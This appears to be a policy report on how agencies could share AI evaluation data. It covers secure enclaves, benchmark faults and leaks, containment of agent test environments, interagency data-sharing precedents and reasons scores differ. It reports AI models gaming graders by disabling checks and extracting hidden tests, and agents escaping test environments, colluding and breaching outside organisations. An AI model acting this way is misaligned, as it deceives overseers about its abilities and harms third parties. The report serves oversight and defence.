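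4. If they need to fit their programs together, they exchange fake versions of the model and the questions to practise on.
5. Both upload the real model, questions and code through encrypted connections.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, but software then checks that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

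Both sides still have to trust the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not to conspire, because together they could break the method's protection.

OpenMined first tried the procedure in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. The trial, described by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a secret one and five rows of a biology dataset in place of secret questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that. People spent the rest reading and approving code, which would take longer in a real test.

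The 2026 pilots used a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, tested it with unused questions from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own private questions about harmful content. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

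The protection was weaker than the seven steps suggest. Google's model depended on private code that the engineers could not easily replace, so the testers could not inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not rebuild all of the enclave's software to confirm its fingerprint. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what software the enclave was running. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge these problems and plan to work on them.

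Google owned the model, supplied the cloud and verified the enclave, so the pilot gave testers only limited protection against deliberate cheating by Google. It gave better protection against accidental leaks, such as an employee adding old logs to a training set, and these may be the more common danger.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) suggests that the double-blind method could be particularly useful for sensitive government tests. If a test ran on a government cloud, the tester would control the machine, and the developer would still have reason to distrust the arrangement. A cloud company that neither owns the model nor runs the test would be fairer to both sides, but it would need security clearance to handle the NSA's classified questions.

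CAISI would also have to adapt the method to harder tests. The pilots ran prompts through a fairly small model on a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many chips. An agent in a hacking test uses tools and attacks other computers over many hours, which gives the reviewers far more code to approve. For now, enclaves are best suited to question sets such as DualChem.

### How a shared mistake spreads

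Keeping a test set secret means fewer people can spot a wrong answer in it. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI keeps mostly private. In June 2026 Epoch published a new version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier, which had 50 problems at launch, now has 43. Anyone who had relied on an older score had to find out whether the errors affected it.

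Public test sets have faults too. SWE-bench Verified, which CAISI used in its assessment of GLM-5.2, has 500 programming problems and uses software to check each solution. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The company also found that leading models had seen some of the set's problems in training.

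The faulty checks affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore score as little as 84%. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% in CAISI's run, so if CAISI used the full set, the model passed at least some of the faulty checks. It may have happened to write the exact solutions those checks required, or it may have seen the problems before, and the score alone can't show which.

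OpenAI audited only problems that models tended to fail, so it would miss checks that accept wrong solutions, which are more likely to be among the problems that models pass. CAISI has found models exploiting such weaknesses in its own tests. Some crashed a server by flooding it with traffic instead of using the flaw the task was about. Others switched off the checks in a program or wrote code that worked only for the test.

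CAISI calls this grader gaming and distinguishes it from solution contamination, in which a model gets information that reveals the answer, as GPT-5 did with the Cybench puzzles. Both make a model look more capable than it is. A check that wrongly rejects good work makes a model look less capable than it is, which is more dangerous in a security test.

If four agencies borrow the same faulty test, they will probably get similar scores, and officials may take the agreement as confirmation. Rerunning the same questions wouldn't reveal the fault, so someone has to read a sample of the questions, answers and transcripts, including some from tasks the model passed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise advises testers to inspect questions by hand where they can and to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

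The EveryEvalEver team repeated some tasks from a public leaderboard to see whether it would get the same results. Different harnesses can produce different scores from the same questions, so the team first had to put both sets of results into one format. Most of the results matched, and the team traced the differences to faults in procedure.

### Versions, corrections and recalls

Every test set in the store needs a version number, and any change to a question, an answer or the scoring code should create a new version. Old scores should stay attached to the old version. If Agency A corrected Intrusion Set 1 in June without creating a new version, a model's score could rise between April and July even though the model had not changed.

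Agencies should also keep the result for each task, not only the total. If a scoring rule is wrong, they can then rescore the saved transcripts without running the model again. If a question is wrong, they can remove it and recalculate. Suppose reviewers find faults in 12 more of the 240 tasks in the invented record, and the model had failed all 12. Its score rises from 40% (96 out of 240) to 42% (96 out of 228). Even this small change could put a model over a threshold.

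Anyone who runs a test should be able to report an error, and the owner should have to reply by a fixed date, perhaps within ten working days. All registered users should see the report and the reply, unless the details would reveal a secret question. The developer has the strongest reason to challenge a low score but can't check questions it hasn't seen, so an outside expert with clearance could review the disputed questions on its behalf.

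A serious fault in a test calls for a recall. The owner would mark the version as withdrawn, tell every agency that had used it, and give a date for the corrected version. Each agency would then tell the officials who had acted on the result. The owner can only notify every agency if it has a list of everyone who ran the test, which is a good reason to require registration even when the questions aren't secret.

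Some test questions stop being useful even though they contain no errors. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks no longer gave useful information about new models. The recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that may be relevant to real dangers. An average over all the tasks would partly hide those gains, so the owners of test sets should drop the easy tasks from new versions and report the difficult ones separately. They should think carefully before publishing the retired questions, because instructions that every model can already give may still be new to a criminal.

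### Checking for leaks

Leaks are common enough that every test set owner should check for them. According to Trask and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found strong signs of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models they examined in 2024. Later research found that models score higher the more test data they have seen, and that this effect is greater in larger models.

An easy precaution is to put a canary string, a unique run of characters, in every file. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the file. But a developer may filter the string out, or the questions may spread without it, so a model that can't reproduce the string may still have been trained on the questions.

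Another check uses a reserve of similar questions that no model has seen. If a model does much better on the old questions than on the reserve, the old ones have probably leaked. The reserve has to be large. With 100 questions in each group and scores near 50%, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points. With 1,000, that falls to about 4 points. A small agency would struggle to build a reserve that big, but several agencies might build one together.

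Testers could also search the training data directly. OpenMined and the research group EleutherAI have shown that outsiders can query a private training dataset without seeing the sensitive data, according to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*. An agency could use a similar method to check whether its test questions appear in the data. The agency would need the developer's cooperation, and the search might miss reworded questions.

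Because none of these checks is reliable on its own, agencies should also log every use of a held-out set. Each run on a developer's servers should count as a possible exposure unless it took place in a verified enclave. After a certain number of exposures, the owner should move some questions out of the held-out set and replace them. ISED thinks owners have to withhold a large share of a test set to reduce contamination much, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

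### Keeping models inside the test environment

Agencies can share test environments for AI agents as well as test questions. An environment might include servers, an imitation company network and copies of websites. Sharing makes sense because a good environment is expensive to build, but a flaw in it would put every agency's tests at risk.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. PYMNTS links the incident to renewed scrutiny of how companies test AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until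 20 July.

Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Two leading developers had therefore lost control of their own tests. A government agency with fewer engineers shouldn't assume it would do better.

A common set of containment rules could require the following:

- Test machines have no internet access unless a named official approves it for a particular test. If a task needs the web, the agent gets a saved copy or a short list of permitted sites.
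- The controls on network traffic run on separate machines that the agent can't alter. The same goes for the scoring code and the answers, since agents may go looking for them.
- Agents can't communicate with one another unless the test requires it, and the testers check this by trying to pass messages between them.
- The environment contains no real passwords, keys or personal data that an agent could use elsewhere.
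- Someone watches the traffic during the test and can stop every agent at once.
- If an agent gets out, the testers warn the affected organisation within hours and then tell every other agency that uses the same environment.

A separate team should try to break out of the environment before its first use and after every major change. Like a test set, the environment also needs a version number and a recall procedure. If one agency finds a security flaw, the others should stop their tests until someone has fixed it.

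Strict containment can make a test less realistic. An agent that can't reach the internet may fail at a task it could do with access, which would lead testers to underestimate it. Testers can partly fix this by building copies of ordinary services, such as email and software libraries, inside the test environment. Where a copy isn't good enough, they should record the restriction with the result, so that nobody mistakes a low score for evidence that the agent is safe.

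Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help here too. If a model changed its harness or its own weights, the fingerprint would no longer match and the enclave would stop. They haven't tested the idea, and it would cover only some escapes. An agent could attack an outside computer through a permitted connection without changing any of the software, so the fingerprint would still match.

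The agencies should agree in advance who is responsible for an escape. The owner of the environment should be responsible for its design, and the agency running the test should be responsible for the settings it chose and for watching the agents. An agency should need the owner's written consent to loosen a restriction, because an escape could interrupt everyone's tests.

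## Why some shared-data bodies receive data and others do not

Access tiers control who can see shared data, but they don't give anyone a reason to contribute it. American agencies have tried to pool data on disease, businesses, chemicals and flight safety, with very different results. The useful facts about each attempt are what data the organisers wanted, who held it, what the holders would gain by sharing it, what the law allowed, and what happened.

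### A health centre that relied on news reports

In 2007 Congress created the National Biosurveillance Integration Center inside the Department of Homeland Security. Its job was to combine other agencies' data on human, animal and plant health, food and the environment, so that officials would notice an outbreak or a biological attack sooner. For example, combined data could alert officials to a threat when a few dead birds and a few unusual hospital visits might look minor separately.

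The centre most wanted raw data from the start of an outbreak, such as the codes that hospitals enter for emergency patients' complaints. Two years later, no federal partner was sending it any raw data, according to GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2009). More than 98% of the data it used came from open sources outside the federal government, such as foreign news reports. Five partners sent finished reports, but these mostly covered events the agencies had already detected. Seven of the 11 partner agencies had signed a general agreement with the centre. Only one had signed the security agreement for sending data. That agreement covered a single source on food safety, and the agency had not yet sent any data from it.

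Taking part was voluntary, and the partners saw little reason to do it. GAO interviewed officials from 14 parts of the 11 agencies. In 12 of the 14, officials were unsure what the centre was for or what they would gain. Half did not understand why it wanted their data, which made it hard to choose what to send. Officials in eight had raised concerns with the centre and had not received prompt or consistent answers.

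Officials in five of the 14 also feared that the centre would misread their data and cause confusion or even panic. The centre needed specialists on loan from the agencies to avoid such mistakes, but in October 2009 only one agency had staff there. Another had let its arrangement lapse, partly for lack of money and partly because it thought the posting had not been very useful. The agencies would not supply data and specialists until they saw good products, but the centre needed both to make them.

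GAO's *Challenges and Options for the National Biosurveillance Integration Center* (2015) reported that five of the centre's 19 partners shared raw data. Eleven of the 19 had major responsibilities for tracking disease, and eight of these found that the centre's products did little or nothing to help them identify outbreaks. They usually got the same information faster from one another, and some of it came from their own published reports. The products were more popular with agencies that had a smaller role in disease tracking and therefore less to contribute. Some of these agencies lacked the staff to read so many sources.

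Legal restrictions blocked some sharing. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not pass on companies' confidential information about contaminated food and drugs. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) received state data under agreements that restricted further sharing. It could release totals, but removing details that might identify patients sometimes took so long that the data were no longer useful.

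Other objections had little to do with the law. One agency worried that sharing too widely could hurt farm trade. The fear was reasonable, since five countries and the European Union had restricted imports of American pigs after a pig virus outbreak. Another agency was wary of Homeland Security because the department also does law enforcement. The centre weakened its own case when it asked partners to rank 13 gaps that it might pay to fill, then funded the third choice because that project was ready to start. Officials at one agency did not know why the centre had passed over the higher-ranked proposals.

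GAO considered giving the centre new legal powers to obtain data, but warned that they might not help. Nobody had shown that combining federal data would detect an outbreak earlier, and about a third of the partners doubted that it could. GAO also considered giving the job to an agency that already tracked disease.

The centre had made some progress by 2023, according to GAO's *National Biosurveillance Integration Center Has Taken Steps to Address Challenges* (2023). The Department of Veterans Affairs let approved analysts use de-identified, aggregated data from its medical records. The centre helped the Interior Department upgrade a wildlife database, which made it easier for state officials to report sick animals and for the centre to extract the data. It also bought access to ambulance records from a private supplier and paid part of the cost of three staff on loan from other agencies.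 Each arrangement reduced the holder's risk, helped it with its own work or involved payment.

The CDC still could not share its raw data, and its officials thought renegotiating its agreements with the states was impractical. Officials from 11 of 12 agencies told GAO they used the centre's products. But GAO chose the 12 agencies partly because they knew the products or took part in the centre's activities, so the figure is weak evidence about agencies that had lost interest.

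The centre's position has since become less certain. Its parent office no longer exists, and Homeland Security has spread the office's staff and money around the department, according to *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). The department's science directorate now plans large investments in biosurveillance and wants more test sites and new posts to lead the work (Wilkinson, 2026, *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*). It is already testing about 16 detection technologies in the New York subway, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS S&T Augurs Major Biosurveillance Investments*. Sensors would give the department some data that it doesn't have to request from anyone, but they can't replace hospital records. The directorate also wants to make it easier to combine data from different federal bodies, so it may run into the same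 problems the centre had.

### Two lists of the same businesses

The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) have been much more willing to share, but the law has stopped them from sharing fully. Foster, Becker and colleagues explain in *A Comparison for the Business Registers* that each agency keeps its own list of American businesses and uses it to choose which ones to survey. Each list covered about 8 million workplaces with employees, according to the National Academies' *Improving Business Statistics Through Interagency Data Sharing* (2006). The Census Bureau builds its list largely from tax records, while BLS relies mainly on state unemployment insurance records.

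A 2002 law, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, allowed the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to share business data with each other and with the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates GDP. It also required them to look for ways to eliminate duplication and reduce the burden on companies, according to the Census Bureau's *Proposed Data Sharing Activity* (2012). The agencies need a written agreement to share data. If companies had to supply the data and did not know that other agencies might see them, the agencies must also notify the public and allow 60 days for comment.

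However, the act left section 6103 of the tax code unchanged. The American Economic Association's *Data Synchronization* (2023) explains that under this section, the Census Bureau can use federal tax information on various types of business, BEA can use it only for corporations, and BLS cannot use it at all. Because the Census Bureau mixes tax data into its list of businesses, BLS can't see those parts of the list either. The Census Bureau does, however, use BLS data to maintain the list, according to *Documenting the Business Register and Related Economic Business Data*.

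Even the sharing that the 2002 act allowed took ten years to start. In November 2012 the two agencies began exchanging selected data on companies with more than one workplace, according to *Improving the Business Register through Data‐Sharing* (Yarbrough, 2014). The Census Bureau surveys such companies about their branches, so some of its data on them doesn't come from tax returns.

The mismatch between the lists makes official statistics less accurate. Productivity is output divided by hours worked, and the two numbers come from different agencies. Suppose an industry produces $100 million of goods in a million hours, or $100 an hour, and one company accounts for a tenth of both. If the Census Bureau counts the company in this industry but BLS puts it in another, the $100 million is divided by only 900,000 hours, and productivity appears to be $111 an hour, 11% too high. Real errors may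 partly cancel out, but it is hard to tell how much without comparing the lists company by company.

The Treasury Department's *Treasury Proposal for Data Sync* (2021) predicted that matching the lists would significantly improve figures on productivity, payroll, employment and average hourly earnings. The AEA has asked Congress to amend section 6103 so that BEA and BLS can receive limited tax data for statistical purposes. It expects the change to bring lower costs and possibly less paperwork for businesses. According to the National Academies, the White House budget office had already sought a change to the tax rules around the time of the 2002 act. Congress does not appear to have made the change yet.

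The restriction has a purpose, since people may be less honest on their tax returns if they think many agencies will read them. But all three agencies already have strict confidentiality rules and the proposal would cover only statistical uses, so the case for changing the law seems strong.

### Tox21, where the partners made new data together

Tox21 (Toxicology in the 21st Century) started in 2008 as a partnership between the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the National Toxicology Program and a laboratory that is now part of the National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS). The FDA joined in 2010. The partners wanted to know how thousands of chemicals affect human cells, because animal tests are too slow and expensive to cover all the chemicals in use. No agency already held most of these data, so the partners had to produce them.

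The EPA, the toxicology programme and NCATS each supplied roughly a third of a shared library of about 10,000 samples, including pesticides, industrial chemicals and medicines. The library contains roughly 8,500 different chemicals because the partners included some more than once, which let them check whether the same chemical gives the same result each time.

NCATS does most of the testing with robots. A typical test exposes cells to each sample at 15 concentrations and is run three times, which produces about 450,000 measurements for the whole library. Chemists check the identity and purity of the samples. The other agencies help choose the tests and interpret the results, which they can compare with what they know about effects on animals and people. The partners put the data online for anyone to use.

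Each supplier of chemicals gets results for the whole library in return for supplying about a third of the samples. The partners also avoided many legal problems because the data describe chemicals rather than patients, and they planned from the start to publish. The biosurveillance centre, by contrast, had to ask for data that other agencies had collected for their own purposes and under their own rules.

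Tox21's results have limits. Cells in a dish don't process chemicals as a whole body does, and the tests last hours or days, while people may be exposed to a chemical for years. Some chemicals evaporate or don't dissolve properly, so the robots can't test them well. Researchers have used the data to predict harm to animals and people, and the predictions tend to improve when the data is combined with information about a chemical's structure. But a worrying result is usually a reason for more testing, not proof that a chemical is dangerous. The screens also don't replace the formal safety tests whose results many countries accept from one another.

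### Airlines that report their own mistakes

In 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. The agency wanted recordings from aircraft computers and employees' reports of their own mistakes. Airlines held most of this information. Crashes are too rare to reveal every danger, but a type of near miss that each airline sees once or twice a year could form a clear pattern when several airlines combine their records.

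Sharing such records is risky for an airline. The FAA could use them to impose a penalty, a newspaper could publish them, or a competitor could use them to attract passengers. ASIAS reduces these risks in several ways.

MITRE, a non-profit company that runs a research centre for the FAA, holds and analyses the airlines' data. Its staff remove the names of airlines and crew before they share findings. They also combine several airlines' records, because removing names may not be enough. If only one airline flies a certain type of aircraft into a small airport, anyone can identify the airline from the aircraft and the place.

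Federal rules also bar the FAA from using recordings from an approved programme to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. A separate law protects information from public release if airlines supplied it voluntarily and disclosure would discourage them from doing so again. A board with leaders from the FAA and industry approves the studies, so airlines have a say in how MITRE uses their data.

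In return, an airline can compare its record with the combined record of the others. If its pilots approach one airport too fast more often than average, it can change their training before an accident happens. More than 40 airlines now take part, and they operate nearly all US commercial flights.

The protections have limited FAA inspectors' access to ASIAS information, some of which could help them decide which problems to look for. Having data also does not ensure that anyone acts on it. Federal records already showed thousands of close approaches between helicopters and airliners near Washington before an airliner and an Army helicopter collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people.

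### What separates the cases

| | Biosurveillance centre | Business lists | Tox21 | ASIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data wanted | Early signs of disease | Names, locations and activities of businesses | Effects of chemicals on cells | Flight recordings and reports of mistakes |
| Holder | Health, farming and wildlife agencies | Census Bureau and BLS | Nobody, until the partners ran the tests | Airlines |
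| Gain for contributors | Little for the main disease agencies | More consistent statistics | Results for the whole library | Comparison with other airlines |
| Law | Privacy, trade secrets and state agreements blocked some sharing | Sharing allowed, except for tax data | Few obstacles | Limits on punishment and public release |
| Result | Few raw data; some access later | Partial exchange after ten years | Large public database | Data from nearly all commercial flights |

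Contributors seem to need both permission to share data and some benefit from sharing it. The statistical agencies had a strong reason to share, but tax law stopped them from exchanging much of what they needed. Some of the biosurveillance centre's partners probably had permission to share more than they did, since in 2009 many did not know why the centre wanted their data. New legal powers might have brought in more data but would not have made the centre's reports more useful to the CDC.

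A body with enforcement powers can still receive voluntary data. Agencies were wary of Homeland Security because of its law enforcement role, but the FAA also punishes airlines and receives far more data through ASIAS. This may be because an outside operator runs ASIAS and written rules limit punishment. Airlines also have an unusually strong shared interest in safety, since a crash at one can make passengers afraid to fly with any of them. The FAA also already regulates them closely. Four cases are too few to show how much each factor matters.

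### Asking other agencies for AI test data

If the Commerce centre wants test results from the NSA and the Energy Department, it would do better to ask for task-by-task scores on a particular test set, for models released since a certain date. A general request for "cyber results" would repeat the biosurveillance centre's mistake. It would also help to explain that the Commerce centre wants the scores so it can find faults in the scoring, and it could send each contributor a comparison within a week. If the NSA learns that one of its tasks marks correct answers as wrong, it has a reason to contribute again.

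Contributors should see a draft before the centre circulates conclusions about their data. They might get two working days to correct mistakes and add a short note of disagreement, but no right to block the report. This would address their fear that the data will be misread and keep a long argument from delaying a warning.

Agencies should also settle permission to share data before they collect any. The CDC can't easily reopen its many agreements with states, but the Commerce centre had agreements with only five developers in May 2026. Each agreement could list the agencies that may receive scores, transcripts and known faults. Without such a list, a promise to keep everything confidential could stop one agency from warning another. If the full data are too sensitive to share, the agency that holds them can remove parts, as Veterans Affairs did. The NSA, for example, could report that a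 model had passed a certain level of difficulty without describing the tasks.

Agencies that run few AI tests themselves, such as a benefits office or an electricity regulator, may gain the most from shared results. A larger contributor, such as the NSA, might learn little from them in return. The agencies with few results to share could offer specialists or realistic tasks instead, or the government could pay the larger contributors for the extra work.

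A legal duty to contribute would help if it specified which data to share and by when. The law behind the biosurveillance centre set a "best efforts" standard for members but left agencies free not to join. A vague duty might also produce late, polished reports instead of the raw results that testers need.

### Asking developers

AI developers and airlines have similar worries. After the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, a company could reasonably fear that a bad test result would take its product off the market. It might also worry that the public, a competitor or the military would see its weaknesses. In return for sharing data, developers could get warnings about new attacks, faults in common tests and ways that agents had escaped from other companies' test environments.

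An ASIAS-style programme would suit reports of escapes, faulty safeguards and other near misses. A research centre with no AI products of its own could hold the reports, and the law could bar agencies from punishing a company solely for what it reported. The protection should not cover deliberate concealment, and regulators should still be able to act on evidence they get elsewhere. Developers should have a say in how the programme protects their secrets but not in which dangers it studies, because they could otherwise block an embarrassing inquiry.

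This arrangement would work badly for a test that finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model. Officials need to know which model it is, because they may have to ask the company to delay it or add safeguards. The result should go to a small group of named officials and include the developer's name. An agency should not promise to ignore such a result in exchange for access to the model.

Anonymity offers frontier developers little protection because there are so few of them. A random guess about who filed a report would be right 2.5% of the time among 40 equally likely airlines, but 20% of the time among five equally likely developers. A developer that knew it had not filed the report would have only four candidates left. The release date, the tools the model used or the style of its answers could then easily identify the developer that filed it.

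Averages don't solve the problem either. If n developers have an average score of m, a company that knows its own score, x, can calculate the average of the others:

(nm − x)/(n − 1)

If five developers average 50% on a test of resistance to attack, one that scored 30% can work out that the other four averaged 55%. With only two developers and the same average, it could work out that its competitor scored exactly 70%. In a group of 40 airlines, an airline could learn almost nothing about any one competitor from the average.

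Agencies should tell developers that removing their names from reports won't reliably hide their identities. Limits on who may see a report and how they may use it would protect developers better, especially with a log of everyone who opens it and penalties for misuse. The programme could publish a general lesson, such as a common flaw in test environments, after the affected companies have had time to fix the problem.

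## Making results from different agencies comparable

Careful testers can judge the same model differently, as CAISI and DeepSeek did with V4 Pro. Officials who receive conflicting scores need to know whether the gap comes from chance, an error or a reasonable difference in method.

### Eight choices that change a score

For each choice below, the option in the middle column will usually give the lower score.

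| Choice | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A compressed copy from a cheap cloud service | The full model from the developer |
| Safeguards | Filters on, with refusals counted as failures | Filters off |
| Prompt | One standard prompt for every model | A prompt tuned to this model |
| Tools | Text only | The model can write and run programs |
| Token budget | Each task stops after a million tokens | Each task can use five million |
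| Attempts | The average of ten tries | A task counts as solved if any of ten tries succeeds |
| Scorer | Software that accepts only an exact answer | A judge that accepts any answer with the right meaning |
| Cheating | Counted as failure | Counted as success, or not noticed |

Agencies can easily overlook differences in model version because they may both record the same name. Cloud companies can compress a model to save memory or limit how much text it reads at once. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the same model can therefore have materially different abilities on different services. It advises testers to try a few questions first and investigate if the results are far from the developer's published scores.

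Two agencies can get the same score from different tests. For example, one agency may use a larger token budget that raises a model's score by as much as its stricter scorer lowers it.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs it, tested OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on the same semi-private games with two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

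The harnesses differ in how much information they carry over between requests. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it gets long. Both are features OpenAI built for its own models.

The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Astra scored 62.7% at the maximum level and 99.9% at the high level.

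| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, the harness alone accounts for a gap of about 36 percentage points. The table also shows that the effect of one setting can depend on another. Across reasoning effort levels, scores vary by about 3 points with the Provider Adapter and by 45 with the Standard harness, so an agency that used only the Provider Adapter would conclude that reasoning effort hardly matters. At maximum effort, the Standard run scored lower even though it cost more ($26,098, compared with $17,332 for the Provider Adapter run).

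It is easy to compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage, like many other reports, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so the fair comparison shows a still-large improvement of 55 points instead of 92. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how two extra features, retained reasoning and condensed history, had tripled Sol's score.

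### Three ways to count cheating

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and got three very different answers:

- If cheating counts as failure, METR's usual rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours.
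- If METR leaves out the attempts that involved cheating, it is about 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, Sol's trial submissions included hidden code that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

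Suppose that, in a simpler test, a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. It scores 40% if the testers count cheating as failure, 60% if they count it as success, and 50% (40 out of 80) if they leave out the 20 tasks. METR's estimates are much further apart because they depend heavily on a few long tasks. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of those tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

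METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

Counting cheating as failure is a sensible default, but it can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. In a hacking test, the cheating may itself be evidence of skill. Agencies should therefore report the number of cheating attempts and the score under each scoring rule. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so two agencies might still detect different amounts of cheating.

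### What the international joint tests found

The international network of government AI institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first joint test, a trial run on a single model in November 2024 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

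The third exercise, on AI agents, appears to be the latest. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists every member except the United States as a participant, though the hacking tests used software from CAISI. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed a guidance document and planned more work on agents when it met in Seoul in July 2026, but does not mention a new joint test.

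Singapore led the first half of the third exercise, which tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. The institutes adapted tasks from public test sets, and Kenya wrote ten new ones. The institutes used 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Singapore ran the tasks on two models, a larger closed one and a smaller open-weight one. Two other models and staff from the institutes judged the same transcripts for whether each agent had behaved safely.

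The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23%. These scores depended heavily on the judge. One judging model's ratings differed from people's on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. The judging models were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. An agency that replaced its staff with a judging model could therefore change a score substantially even if the tested model stayed the same.

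Human annotators also disagreed with one another. They had to decide, for example, whether it was safe for an agent to send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some always chose pass or fail, while others more readily marked a difficult case as "not applicable".

Such habits may explain a small mismatch in the results. The chapter on Farsi, from Canada's institute, gives the larger model's English pass rate as 57.1%, while France's chapter on French gives 60%. If the model passed 89 of 156 tasks, its rate would be 57.1%, and leaving out eight tasks as unclassifiable would raise it to 60.1%, though there may be another explanation for the mismatch.

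A model can also look safe because it is less capable. In Farsi, both agents were less likely than in English to obey malicious instructions hidden in files and websites. Canada's team suspects they were worse at following Farsi instructions in general, and expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

Britain led the second half of the exercise, on hacking. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says that three members ran the tests: the EU's AI Office, Britain and Australia. They gave two open models, E and F, the 40 Cybench puzzles and 79 from another set, Intercode. All three started from common settings, with ten attempts at each task, 2.5 million tokens and the same temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Each then varied some of them.

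Some changes mattered much less than the institutes expected. Doubling the token budget produced almost no extra successes, and changing the prompt had no statistically significant effect. But Model E's Intercode score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. Model F was less sensitive to temperature, perhaps because other settings already limited how random its answers could be. So two testers who set the same temperature may still be testing under different conditions. The exercise's closing summary swaps the two models, which is a good reason for testers to share the underlying data too.

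Chance and faults in the test environment also affected the scores. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, so two agencies that ran each task once could easily get different results on many of them. A keyword search found signs of environment faults in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one task named a file that did not exist, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

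Seah and colleagues wanted to improve methods more than to rank models, and the exercise showed which settings deserve attention. It is less useful for judging how closely institutes agree, because the main statistical analysis accounted for the benchmark, token limit, tools, prompt and temperature, but not for which institute ran the test. Including the institute would show how much testers' results differ when they believe they are doing the same thing.

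### What current guidance settles

CAISI's draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, is the closest thing to a common American method for benchmark tests. Adoption is voluntary, and CAISI accepted comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. The international network based much of its guidance on the draft and still linked to the draft version in July.

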